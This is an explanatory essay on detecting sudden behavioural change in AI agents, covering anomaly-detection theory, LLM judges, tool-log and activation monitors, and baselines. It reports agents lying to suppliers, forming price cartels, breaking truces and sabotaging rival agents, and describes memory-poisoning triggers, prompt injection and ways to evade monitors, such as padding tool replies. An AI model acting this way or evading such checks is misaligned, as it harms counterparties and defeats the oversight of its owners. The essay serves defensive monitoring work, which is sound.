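# Detecting sudden changes in an AI agent's behaviour from its own history

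## What counts as a sudden behavioural deviation

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling a tool, sending a message or making an offer, over many steps with little human direction. Some agents now buy and negotiate for their owners, and an agent that has dealt fairly with others for months may abruptly stop doing so. Detecting this from the agent's own record is a problem in anomaly detection, the part of statistics and computer science concerned with finding patterns in data that do not fit expected behaviour.

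Suppose a company's purchasing agent buys parts from several supplier agents. After each interaction, an observer labels the purchasing agent's conduct "cooperative" if it bargained honestly and kept its word, or "aggressive" if it lied about a rival's quote, made threats or broke a commitment. For months about 5% of its interactions are aggressive, and then from one day onward 40% are.

The numbers are made up, but agents of this kind exist. Andon Labs is a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines whose agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. The company also built a simulated version, in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, over a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

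### The terms

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals and the less a human specifies how. The paper does not count a bare language model as an agent. The purchasing agent consists of a model, its instructions, its memory and the tools it can call, so its behaviour can change while the model stays the same. A learning agent is one whose behaviour changes through training, memory or experience after its owner deploys it.

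Peers and registries might notice a change from outside the agent. A peer is another agent that deals with the agent and sees only those dealings. Each supplier agent, for example, is a peer of the purchasing agent and can't see how it treats the other suppliers. A registry is a service that lists agents under lasting identities and may keep records or scores of their conduct. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry in which an authority checks an agent's identity and capabilities before issuing its certificate. This check doesn't establish how the agent will act later. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that authentic agents may degrade or turn malicious, and recommends reputation scores that draw on latency, error rates and safety violations. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), most existing work concerns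 static registration of identities or conventional reputation for network nodes.

The baseline is the description of normal behaviour against which an observer compares new behaviour. In the example it is a single number, 5%. A deviation is any departure from the baseline, harmful or not. If the share of aggressive dealings had risen by one percentage point a week for 35 weeks, it would have reached the same 40% through drift, which is gradual change. A sudden deviation has a change point, the moment when the process generating the behaviour changes. Nobody observes that moment directly, because the purchasing agent was sometimes aggressive before it and is still cooperative more often than not afterwards, so the first aggressive dealing after the change looks just like earlier ones.

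Outlier detection looks for individual interactions that are unusual, while change-point detection tests whether the process producing them has changed. *Outlier Detection for Temporal Data* (Gupta, 2014) describes the two tasks as closely related parts of a broader field.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The standard vocabulary comes from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), which defines anomalies as patterns that "do not conform to a well defined notion of normal behavior" and divides them into point, contextual and collective anomalies.

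A point anomaly is a single observation far from the rest, such as one enormous charge on a credit card. In the purchasing agent's record, it might be a demand for 90% off when the agent has never before asked for more than 10%. The observer could not detect this from the two labels alone, because both already occur in the history. The observer would also have to record the size of each demand.

A contextual anomaly is unusual only in the circumstances in which it occurs. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in the week of Christmas. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly, even though the shopper has spent that much before. Similarly, if the purchasing agent has only ever been aggressive with suppliers that deliver late, one aggressive dealing with a punctual supplier is a contextual anomaly.

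In a collective anomaly, the observations are unusual as a group, even if each would seem normal by itself. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer log in which a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer each occur harmlessly elsewhere, but in sequence make up a typical attack. The jump from 5% to 40% is of this type, because aggressive dealings had occurred before and only their frequency is unusual. An ordinary outlier detector that checks the labelled dealings one at a time will probably find nothing. In 2009 most research dealt with point anomalies, and Chandola and colleagues left methods for collective anomalies out of their survey because they differ enough from other methods to need separate treatment.

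Comparing an agent with its own past also treats the agent as the context for judging its behaviour. Some card issuers build a profile for each cardholder and check every purchase against it. Chandola and colleagues class this as contextual detection, with the cardholder as the context. Similarly, a 40% rate might be unremarkable among purchasing agents in general but a large departure for this one.

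### What can produce the same change

At least seven different causes could leave the same record of labels.

The owner may have moved the agent to a new model version. Andon Labs' tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, suggest that this can greatly change how an agent bargains. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in other recent Claude models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found it again in Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. These tests compared different models, each running its own business, rather than one agent before and after an upgrade. It therefore takes a small inference to conclude that an upgrade would suddenly change a working agent's behaviour.

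New instructions from the owner can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly, even when the model is unchanged. For example, an order to cut costs by a fifth before the end of the quarter may cause such a change, though nothing in the agent has gone wrong.

Altered memory is another possibility, and it doesn't require an attacker. Many agents see only a sliding window of recent text, and *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may discard early but important instructions. An agent could lose a rule against inventing rival quotes this way after a few months of correspondence.

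An outsider can also hijack the agent through its input. In a prompt injection, text that the agent should treat as information, such as a supplier's message or a web page, contains instructions that the agent follows. Simpler methods sometimes work too. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include agents that simply complied with people who were not their owners.

A hidden trigger can delay the effect of tampering. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that plants a malicious instruction in an agent's long-term memory. In their example, an attacker hides an instruction to schedule meetings for "John Doe" without confirmation in the comments of an uploaded file. The agent stores it as an internal directive and behaves normally for days. When a message later mentions that John Doe needs a meeting, the agent retrieves the directive and books the meeting without the usual check. Someone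 who watches only the agent's behaviour would place the change point on the day of the booking, while someone who inspects its memory would place it on the day of the upload.

The agent may also have learned that aggression works. *MI9* (2025), a proposal for governing agents while they run, describes a trading agent that optimises for profit and gradually adopts more aggressive strategies, though each action is legitimate by itself. That gradual change is drift, but a learned strategy could still appear as a jump if the agent finds a tactic that works and then repeats it with every supplier.

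Finally, the change may be a response to hostility from the suppliers. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes Anthropic on an experiment in which three agents had to migrate the same software, each to a different programming language. By Anthropic's account, all the models it tested quickly took the others' interference for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage, disabling one another's user accounts, running scripts that killed competing processes, and planting malicious code disguised as another agent's. Similarly, if a purchasing agent has a fixed rule of answering aggression with aggression and its suppliers turn hostile, its rate may go from 5% to 40% even though the rule, and in one good sense the agent, is still the same.

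The labels cannot separate these causes, which takes other evidence, such as version records or the contents of memory.

### Deviation and harm

A purchasing agent that has been aggressive in 40% of its dealings since its first day has a baseline of 40%, so continuing at that rate is not a deviation, and a detector that compares the agent with its own history will not flag it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes in Andon Labs' test and broke 11 truces across all runs, against two for GPT and one for Kimi, a rival model. A supplier who had relied on one of those truces would have seen a sudden change, but over a longer record, breaking truces is normal behaviour for such an agent.

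Comparison with other agents does not fully solve this problem. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a scheme for monitoring groups of learning agents, adds up each agent's departures from a reference and flags agents whose total is more than $k$ standard deviations above the group's average. Misbehaving agents raise both the average and the spread, so misbehaviour that is common enough no longer counts as a deviation from the group. Among $n$ agents, fewer than $n/(1+k^2)$ can be flagged at once. In the worked example with eight agents, the detector can flag at most two, even if five are adversaries.

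Statistical baselines catch abrupt departures, but *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, warns that they may also lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists and becomes part of the baseline. A sufficiently advanced system could blend into normal behaviour, according to one expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI.

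Harmless agents change abruptly too. Opus 4.8 behaved very differently from its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in ways most suppliers would welcome: it took part in price cartels less than earlier models and showed no deception. Its owner might have objected, because in Andon Labs' test it sent roughly thirty times more money to fraudulent wholesalers than Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". A detector looking for any change in bargaining style would have reason to flag Opus 4.8. *BE-CTDE* describes a simpler case, in which an agent departs from the reference while acting honestly because it picks its actions partly at random or because the environment alters its results. The size of the departure therefore measures inconsistency rather than malice.

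Deviation is still worth watching for because a list of known attacks cannot cover new ones. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* converged on anomaly detection as the most practical method, and one called it the best available approach to previously unseen threats. But other interviewees said that in cybersecurity, human-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags.

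### Anomaly flagging without a definition

Proposals for monitoring agents have called for anomaly detection for several years, mostly without defining an anomaly. In 2024 Chan and colleagues set out three measures for making agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their monitoring rules are fairly specific and include limits on tools, caps on usage and checks for leaked information. They also suggest correlated price movements as an indicator of collusion. But they give anomalies only one sentence: "Behaviors can also be flagged for anomalies." They do not specify what to compare behaviour with, over how many actions, or how many mistaken flags to accept. This is reasonable in a paper that offers a range of policy options and asks for more research on their feasibility.

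The security proposals of 2025 are more detailed and share the idea of "zero trust", meaning that a system verifies an agent at every interaction instead of relying on an earlier check. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's identity document lists the tools it may use, and an attempt to use any other tool counts as an anomaly. A second check compares the agent's contacts with a graph of its typical ones. The purchasing agent would pass both checks because only the content of its messages has changed. It still uses the same tools to send the same kinds of message to the same suppliers.

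Huang and colleagues come closer, since they do want to measure conduct. They give each agent a "behavioural fingerprint" $BF_i$, a list of numbers for its decision patterns, interaction style, use of resources and timing, and define

$$\text{Deviation}_i(t) = \lVert BF_i(t) - BF_i^{\text{baseline}} \rVert,$$

the distance between the fingerprint now and the baseline. Above a threshold, the system demands further proof of identity. The formula has the right shape, but it leaves nearly every hard choice to the reader. Huang and colleagues give no procedure for turning a decision pattern into a number, no rule for choosing the stretch of history that supplies the baseline, and no value for the threshold or for a tolerable rate of false alarms. They also update the fingerprints continually, which bears on how soon 40% aggression would itself become normal.

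The gap matters for the paper's main theorem, an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds. The bound multiplies the security layers' chances of missing the attack, assuming that the layers fail independently. The theorem takes each layer's detection probability as given, but nobody can state that probability for a behavioural monitoring layer until someone defines the deviation it should detect.

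Later work still does not define a sudden behavioural deviation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes anomaly detection as identifying "departures from normal or expected agent behavior", which depends on what counts as normal. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents question one another after a failure, instructs them to look for deviations from the "expected functioning" of any component, human or machine. Wang and colleagues define a different concept, an anomaly, as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. Under this definition, a purchasing agent that lies to its suppliers but gets every part delivered on time has no anomaly.

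Some proposals fill part of this gap. *MI9* keeps a separate baseline for each goal and looks for behaviour that changes while the goal stays constant, which would help avoid flagging an agent whose owner has issued new orders. *DART* (2026), a reputation scheme for groups of agents, sets a numerical threshold. In its experiment, three of 22 agents turn malicious at round 30, and the system quarantines any agent whose recent rate of anomalous tasks reaches 0.65. If each aggressive dealing counted as one anomalous task, the purchasing agent would usually stay below that threshold, even though its rate had risen eightfold to 40%.

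*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) is the most explicit about statistics. It treats detection as a change-point problem, measures each quantity against a baseline average, and adjusts its threshold to keep the alarm rate near a target. However, the quantities describe a whole group of agents: the inequality of their rewards, the similarity between their action streams, and the length of a queue at a shared resource. One purchasing agent could start lying to its suppliers without changing any of these much.

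## Turning an agent's conduct into something measurable

To detect that a single purchasing agent has begun to lie, an observer needs measurements of that agent rather than of its whole group. The agent produces messages, tool calls and payments, but a statistical test takes a sequence of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, one for each dealing, session or week. The observer therefore needs a rule for converting conduct into numbers, and no test can recover information that the rule discards. The rule can use four kinds of signal.

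| Signal | What goes in | Score that comes out | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions and payoffs | Transcripts, offers and final terms | A 0 or 1 for each dealing, or an amount of money | A peer for its own dealings, the owner for all of them |
| Features of tool use | The log of the agent's tool calls | A suspicion score for each session | Whoever runs the agent |
| Embeddings of answers | Repeated answers to the same questions | The distance between answers at two dates | Anyone who may question the agent |
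| Internal activations | The model's internal state as it writes | The distance from the average state in normal runs | Whoever holds the model's weights |

### Labelled actions and payoffs

Payoffs need little interpretation because the record already contains the price of a part, the delivery date and whether a deal closed. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, extracts the outcome of each conversation without a language model and uses language-model graders only to assess conduct.

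But payoffs measure aggression poorly. Suppose a part costs a supplier 70 dollars to make and the supplier asks for 100. The purchasing agent could offer 80, offer 80 and threaten to post false complaints, or politely refuse to deal. The supplier earns 10 dollars if it accepts 80, with or without the threat, and nothing if the agent refuses. Judged by the supplier's payoff, the threat is no worse than ordinary haggling, and the polite refusal is the most hostile reply.

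The observer therefore has to label the conduct itself, and a single label such as "aggressive" lumps together different kinds of acts. *Inter-Agent Influence* uses separate flags for advocacy beyond a neutral presentation, for a coercive consequence or ultimatum, and for declining to advocate at all. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark for privacy among negotiating agents, distinguishes lying, threatening, shaming, manipulation and power seeking, among others. It counts a behaviour as present if it occurs at any point in a conversation, and by this count GPT-4 was manipulative in 87.8% of cases under one type of instruction. This works for comparing models but would be a poor signal of change, because an agent that went from one manipulative message per conversation to ten would get the same score.

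Tone is also an unreliable sign of a threat, because an agent can threaten calmly or sound angry while making only a low offer. The test prompts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which describe an airline negotiating landing fees with an airport, vary the airline's tone separately from how obvious its threat is.

Few owners will read thousands of transcripts, so a language model usually has to do the labelling. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of AI negotiators, used GPT-4.1 to label the strategy in each turn of a negotiation. Three people who checked a sample agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model's average agreement with them was 0.62.

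If the judge's error rates are known, an observer can correct for them. Let $\theta$ be the true share of aggressive dealings, $q_1$ the share of aggressive dealings that the judge catches, and $q_0$ the share of cooperative dealings that it clears. The judge will then report a rate of

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. Suppose the judge catches 80% of aggressive dealings and clears 90% of cooperative ones. When the purchasing agent's true rate of aggressive dealings is 5%, the judge will report 13.5%, and most of the dealings it flags will be cooperative. When the true rate rises to 40%, the judge will report 38%. The formula recovers the true rates, and so the full 35-point rise. Without it, the rise appears to be only 24.5 points,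 because the judge's errors multiply every change by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.7 here. The change still shows in the raw labels, but the observer needs more dealings to be sure of it.

A change in the judge can also shift the reported rate. If the provider updates the judge and it then clears only 60% of cooperative dealings, the rate rises from 13.5% to 42% even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. An observer who changes judges should regrade the old transcripts.

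The correction introduces error of its own, because the observer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample of dealings with trusted labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier statistical work in which the corrected rate could have a larger error than the raw one, with a variance that grows as $1/(q_0+q_1-1)^2$. This makes the corrected rate close to useless for a judge only slightly better than chance. The paper also warns against using one calibration for two models when the judge errs differently on each. If an owner upgrades the purchasing agent's model, the error rates measured on the old model's messages may not hold for the new one's.

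### Features of tool use

Agents act by calling tools, such as a mail client, a payment service or a web browser. Whoever runs the agent can log each call with its arguments and the tool's reply, though suppliers normally can't see this log. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested how well such logs reveal that an outsider has hijacked an agent by planting instructions in a tool's reply. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that contained both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

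Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors mainly on AgentDrift, 12,536 synthetic agent sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The simplest detector is a logistic regression on ten features that ignore the tools' names, including the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the tools' replies. A combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool. A third is a small recurrent neural network that processes the tool calls in order. Each detector gives a finished session $\tau$ a score $f(\tau)$ and flags the session if the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

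The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random hijacked session above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If attackers hijacked only 2% of sessions, the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 hijacks in every 1,000 sessions and wrongly flag about 188 clean sessions, so only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. That share depends on the mix of clean sessions, because the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The share would be 3.9% if every clean session were a hard negative and 11.7% if none were.

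An observer who compares an agent with its own past can tolerate a steady rate of false flags. If a detector wrongly flags 19% of an agent's sessions every month, then 19% is the baseline and only a rise matters. The comparison becomes misleading when the rate of false flags changes but the agent's conduct doesn't, and new tools can cause this.

To test for it, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a random share of the tools from detectors they had already trained. With every name hidden, the combined detector's AUROC fell to 0.787 and the recurrent network's fell from 0.936 to 0.674. Both were then worse than the simple detector, which doesn't use tool names and stayed at 0.830. The simple detector was already ahead, or close to it, when about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar. The share of harmless sessions falsely flagged rose from 19% to 66% for the combined detector and from 4.5%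 to 74% for the recurrent network.

The network failed because every tool in its training data was known, so it never learned how to handle the input that stands for "unknown tool". When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, false flags stayed between 5% and 7%. Without this precaution, the purchasing agent might suddenly look more suspicious on the day its owner gives it a new set of shipping tools.

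Attackers can also control some of what the detectors measure. The simple detector gave the most weight to the average length of the tools' replies, and an attacker who plants an instruction in a reply can choose how long that text is. When 1,200 characters of padding were added, the combined detector caught 3% of attacks, down from 77%. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent.

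None of the trained detectors worked on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The same types of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so its runs do contain a signal that these detectors can learn.

On AgentDrift, a detector that read the full text of each session learned quirks of the program that generated the sessions, such as the token "2026", which was common in benign sessions and rare in attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in none of the benign ones. High scores on either benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can recognise how hijacked agents behave. The study covers only two benchmarks, with 392 benign AgentDojo sessions, and includes no attacker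 who adapts to the detector, though I expect adaptation would make detection harder.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, did transfer, although it was trained on neither benchmark. It gives a language model the user's instructions and a list of the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest one serves an aim other than the user's. With Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. That score may overstate its performance, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on the same benchmark. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, the monitor's own decision rule would still produce about nine false alerts for each correct one. Checking for aims other than the user's is also the wrong test for some kinds of aggression. For example, a purchasing agent that invents a rival's quote to save money is pursuing the goal its owner set.

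### Embeddings of answers to fixed questions

An observer can also interview the agent. Its live dealings are hard to compare from one month to the next because the suppliers and goods vary, but an interview can repeat the same questions. Bridgeford and Helm (2025) build on this idea in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space, needs only an agent's answers.

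1. Choose $M$ questions. One for the purchasing agent might be: "A supplier asks whether you have a lower quote. You don't. What do you reply?"
2. Put each question to each agent $R$ times, because the answers vary. An embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar lists of numbers, converts every answer into such a list. Average the $R$ lists for each question. Agent $n$ at time $t$ is now a table $\bar{X}_n^{(t)}$ with one row per question.
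3. Measure the distance between every pair of tables,
$$D_{nn'}^{(t,t')} = \lVert \bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')} \rVert_F,$$
which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. With $N$ agents and $T$ dates, this gives a matrix with $NT$ rows and $NT$ columns.
4. Draw a map with only a few dimensions, on which each agent at each date is a point $\psi_n^{(t)}$. Place the points so that the distances between them match the matrix as closely as possible.
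5. Take the distance between an agent's points at two dates as its score. To find out whether the score is large, pool the agent's answers from both dates, divide them at random into two groups many times, and see how far apart the groups usually land.

Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. All of them used the same small language model, and each had access to one real member's tweets up to a given date. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, they asked every simulated member 100 questions each about public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate, repeating each question 25 times. The largest shifts in the public health answers clustered around the first two years of COVID-19 (a rank correlation of 0.51, $p = 0.014$). The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for general politics (0.34), and close to zero for candy (0.01).

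The simulated members' answers changed somewhat on every topic, so without the candy questions for comparison, a shift in the public health answers would have been hard to interpret. Someone monitoring the purchasing agent could likewise mix questions about honesty towards suppliers with questions about, say, packaging, and look for a change in the honesty answers that doesn't appear in the packaging answers.

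In simulations with a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the test wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents. For an agent tested weekly, that is about three to five false alarms a year. A variant that uses separate answers for drawing the map and computing the score has a false-alarm rate close to 5%, but it misses somewhat more real changes.

Choosing the questions is harder, and Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge having no principled way to decide when a set is broad enough. If no question touches on rival quotes, an agent that starts inventing them may not move on the map. The method also treats each answer as independent of the conversation before it, so it could miss an agent that turns aggressive only after a third late delivery. Because step 2 keeps only averages, the distance stays roughly the same if answers become more erratic around the same average. The congressional experiment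 doesn't cover an agent that answers interview questions as before but bargains differently.

A large score doesn't identify the cause either, since a swapped model and a new batch of memories could move the point equally far. Some movement is normal for an agent with memory. Bridgeford and Helm leave distinguishing normal from anomalous movement to future work, though *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) builds a monitoring chart on the same map.

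Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, applies embeddings to a different text: the prompts that a user gives a coding agent. The tool compares each prompt $q$ with short "anchor" sentences that describe good and bad working habits. It then computes

$$\text{drift}(q) = \text{score}^{+}(q) - \text{score}^{-}(q),$$

where $\text{score}^{+}$ is the weighted average similarity to the three closest good anchors and $\text{score}^{-}$ is the same for the bad ones. A low value triggers an alert. The tool needs no access to the model, but it also never scores what the agent does. If the purchasing agent's owner ordered it to cut costs at any price, the score might move. If the agent began to lie under unchanged orders, it would not.

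The evidence for Nautilus Compass is thin. Wang wrote 100 test prompts by hand, half of them good and half bad. With anchors phrased as maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC was 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person sentences about concrete tasks raised it to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. It reached 0.92 only after Wang turned patterns from misclassified test prompts into ten new anchors, so, as Wang acknowledges, this figure does not estimate performance on new prompts. In the abstract, Wang claims 0.83 on a separate set of prompts from real sessions, but gives no result in the section describing that set and promises the numbers later. Still, the rise from 0.51 to 0.79 came from wording alone, so the wording of interview questions might matter just as much.

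### Internal activations

As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use them to look for compromised agents whose messages still seem harmless. They record the final layer's activation $h$ at the last token of each response, and average it over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of responses from runs known to be normal:

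$$\mu_{\text{normal}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert h \rVert$ means that only the direction of each activation counts. The score of agent $i$ at time $t$ is its distance from this average,

$$\delta_i^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\!\left(h_i^{(t)}, \mu_{\text{normal}}\right),$$

which is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Xu and colleagues flag an agent when the score exceeds 0.12, an angle of about 28 degrees.

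In tests on groups of agents under five attacks, which used disguised prompt injections, tampered tool outputs and poisoned memories, the method wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of attacks caught, was between 0.92 and 0.95. G-Safeguard, a detector that analyses the network of messages between agents, averaged about 0.71 when the agents worked in rounds and 0.43 when they worked independently. (The abstract gives G-Safeguard's score for independent agents as 0.38, which doesn't match the detailed results.) About 50 normal runs were enough for a stable average, and the scoring added only 0.22% to the model's running time.

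These results are much better than those from tool logs, but the task was somewhat different. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled examples of attacks, which an owner worried about an unknown kind of change won't have. Every attack also put altered text into the agents' input, so the score may partly reflect strange input rather than a change in the agents' reasoning. An agent that has learned from experience that lying is useful would be a harder test, because its input could look entirely normal.

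A change in the agent's tasks can also cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues applied the average from commonsense questions to tasks that used tools, the method flagged every normal response. It still did so after they added 100 normal runs on the new tasks to the original 100. With 300 added, false alarms fell to 7%. They say an owner who knows about the change can discard the old average and compute a new one from 50 to 100 runs. Until then, a purchasing agent that moves from buying bolts to negotiating leases could look as if someone had hijacked it.

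Distance from an average shows how far an activation has moved, but not whether it has moved towards hostility or towards, say, a more formal style. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supply a direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines the vector for a trait as the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses:

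$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Projecting a new activation onto $v$ gives a score for that trait. For instance, an owner could build a vector for threatening conduct and record the purchasing agent's score for every message it sends.

Later work supports the idea, with reservations. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), persona scores predicted how strongly a model expressed each trait tested. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits, nine of them specific to agents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds the vectors informative across stages of training, which matters for an agent that continues to learn, but treats them as a summary rather than a full account of the mechanism. *Neural Transparency* also notes that models often refuse to produce examples of safety-relevant traits, which probably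 include threats and deceit. This leaves fewer responses to average and may make those vectors less accurate.

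## Setting a baseline for an agent that learns

An observer who can score the purchasing agent's conduct still has to decide which scores are normal, and many security teams say they can't do this for AI agents. In November 2026 Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-monitoring software, published a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. IT Brew gives 43.6% for those who had difficulty defining normal behaviour, possibly from a different question. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Help Net Security) reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the task.

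These figures come from a vendor that sells products to solve this problem, and they record opinions, not measured performance. They are also hard to reconcile with each other, since 87% of the teams claimed that behavioural baselining in general was mostly or fully in operation. One possible explanation is that most of those baselines describe people. About three quarters of respondents kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half did for AI agents. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at Exabeam, another vendor, explains that baselines for people don't carry over to agents because people keep regular hours and use the same few applications, while an agent may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds.

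### Four baselines

An observer could compare the purchasing agent with its recent past, similar agents, a declaration of what it is supposed to do, or a fixed reference period.

An observer can build an adaptive baseline from the agent's recent past, such as its last 200 interactions, and update it continually. This avoids flagging habits that are unusual but harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, describes learning what is normal for each identity as the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. Used alone, however, detectors of this kind raised far too many alerts. They became precise only when the system gave rare signals more weight, added them up for each identity and passed them between linked identities. An adaptive baseline also misses conduct that was bad from the start, and change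 slow enough to become part of the baseline.

Comparing an agent with similar agents removes the effect of shared events. If the price of steel doubles and every purchasing agent bargains harder, none of them stands out. For the same reason, the comparison misses a faulty update that makes them all dishonest at once. A less common method compares an agent with a copy of itself. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures how much a model trusts its partners by comparing it with a "memoryless" version, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. An owner could likewise send the same supplier messages to the purchasing agent and to a copy without its memory. If only the original turned aggressive, the cause would probably be something in its memory. If a new model had caused the change, both would turn aggressive, so the comparison would not detect it.

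A declaration can serve as a baseline from the agent's first day, and it doesn't shift as the agent learns. Exabeam's open-source tool Praxen checks an agent before deployment against a "remit", a policy contract stating what the agent may do, which resources it may use and what limits it must respect. But a declaration covers only what its writer thought of. A remit that lists approved suppliers and a spending limit would not stop an agent from lying about rival quotes. Declarations can also change. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors the outside servers that supply agents with tools, counts a change in a server's description of itself as one sign of drift, though it does not treat a change alone as malicious.

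A baseline taken from a fixed period, such as the agent's first three months of work, doesn't shift when the agent changes slowly, but it goes out of date. Wang had this problem with Nautilus Compass, whose anchor sentences gradually stopped matching what users asked for. In Wang's solution, users mark alerts as right or wrong, the tool proposes new anchors, and both the old and new sets go through a full evaluation before any replacement. The baseline therefore changes only after someone has judged the evidence. A harmful change that never produced an alert or a borderline score would still escape review.

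The table shows how the four baselines would treat changes in the share of aggressive dealings.

| Change | Recent past | Similar agents | Declaration | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent jumps from 5% to 40% | Alarm at first | Alarm | Alarm if it forbids the conduct | Alarm |
| One agent rises slowly to 40% | Probably no alarm | Alarm eventually | Alarm if it forbids the conduct | Alarm eventually |
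| One agent is at 40% from its first day | No alarm | Alarm if the others are lower | Alarm if it forbids the conduct | No alarm |
| All agents jump to 40% together | Alarm at first | No alarm | Alarm if it forbids the conduct | Alarm |

### Agents without a history

A new agent has no history to serve as a baseline, and a short history gives only a rough one. If one of its first 20 dealings is aggressive, the observed rate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. With ten aggressive dealings out of 200, the interval narrows to between 2.4% and 9%. Until the agent has a longer history, an observer can't tell whether it has become more aggressive or was always that way.

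A common statistical compromise is to start from similar agents and give the agent's own record more weight as it grows. Suppose similar agents are aggressive in 6% of dealings, and the observer lets this count as much as $n_0 = 50$ dealings of the new agent's own. After $n$ dealings, of which $a$ were aggressive, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{0.06\,n_0 + a}{n_0 + n}.$$

If one of an agent's first ten dealings is aggressive, the estimated rate is 6.7%, compared with 10% from the agent's own record alone. If 18 of the first 450 are aggressive, the estimate is 4.2%, close to the agent's own 4%. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the similar agents are chosen, and a newly listed agent may have been built to look like those agents.

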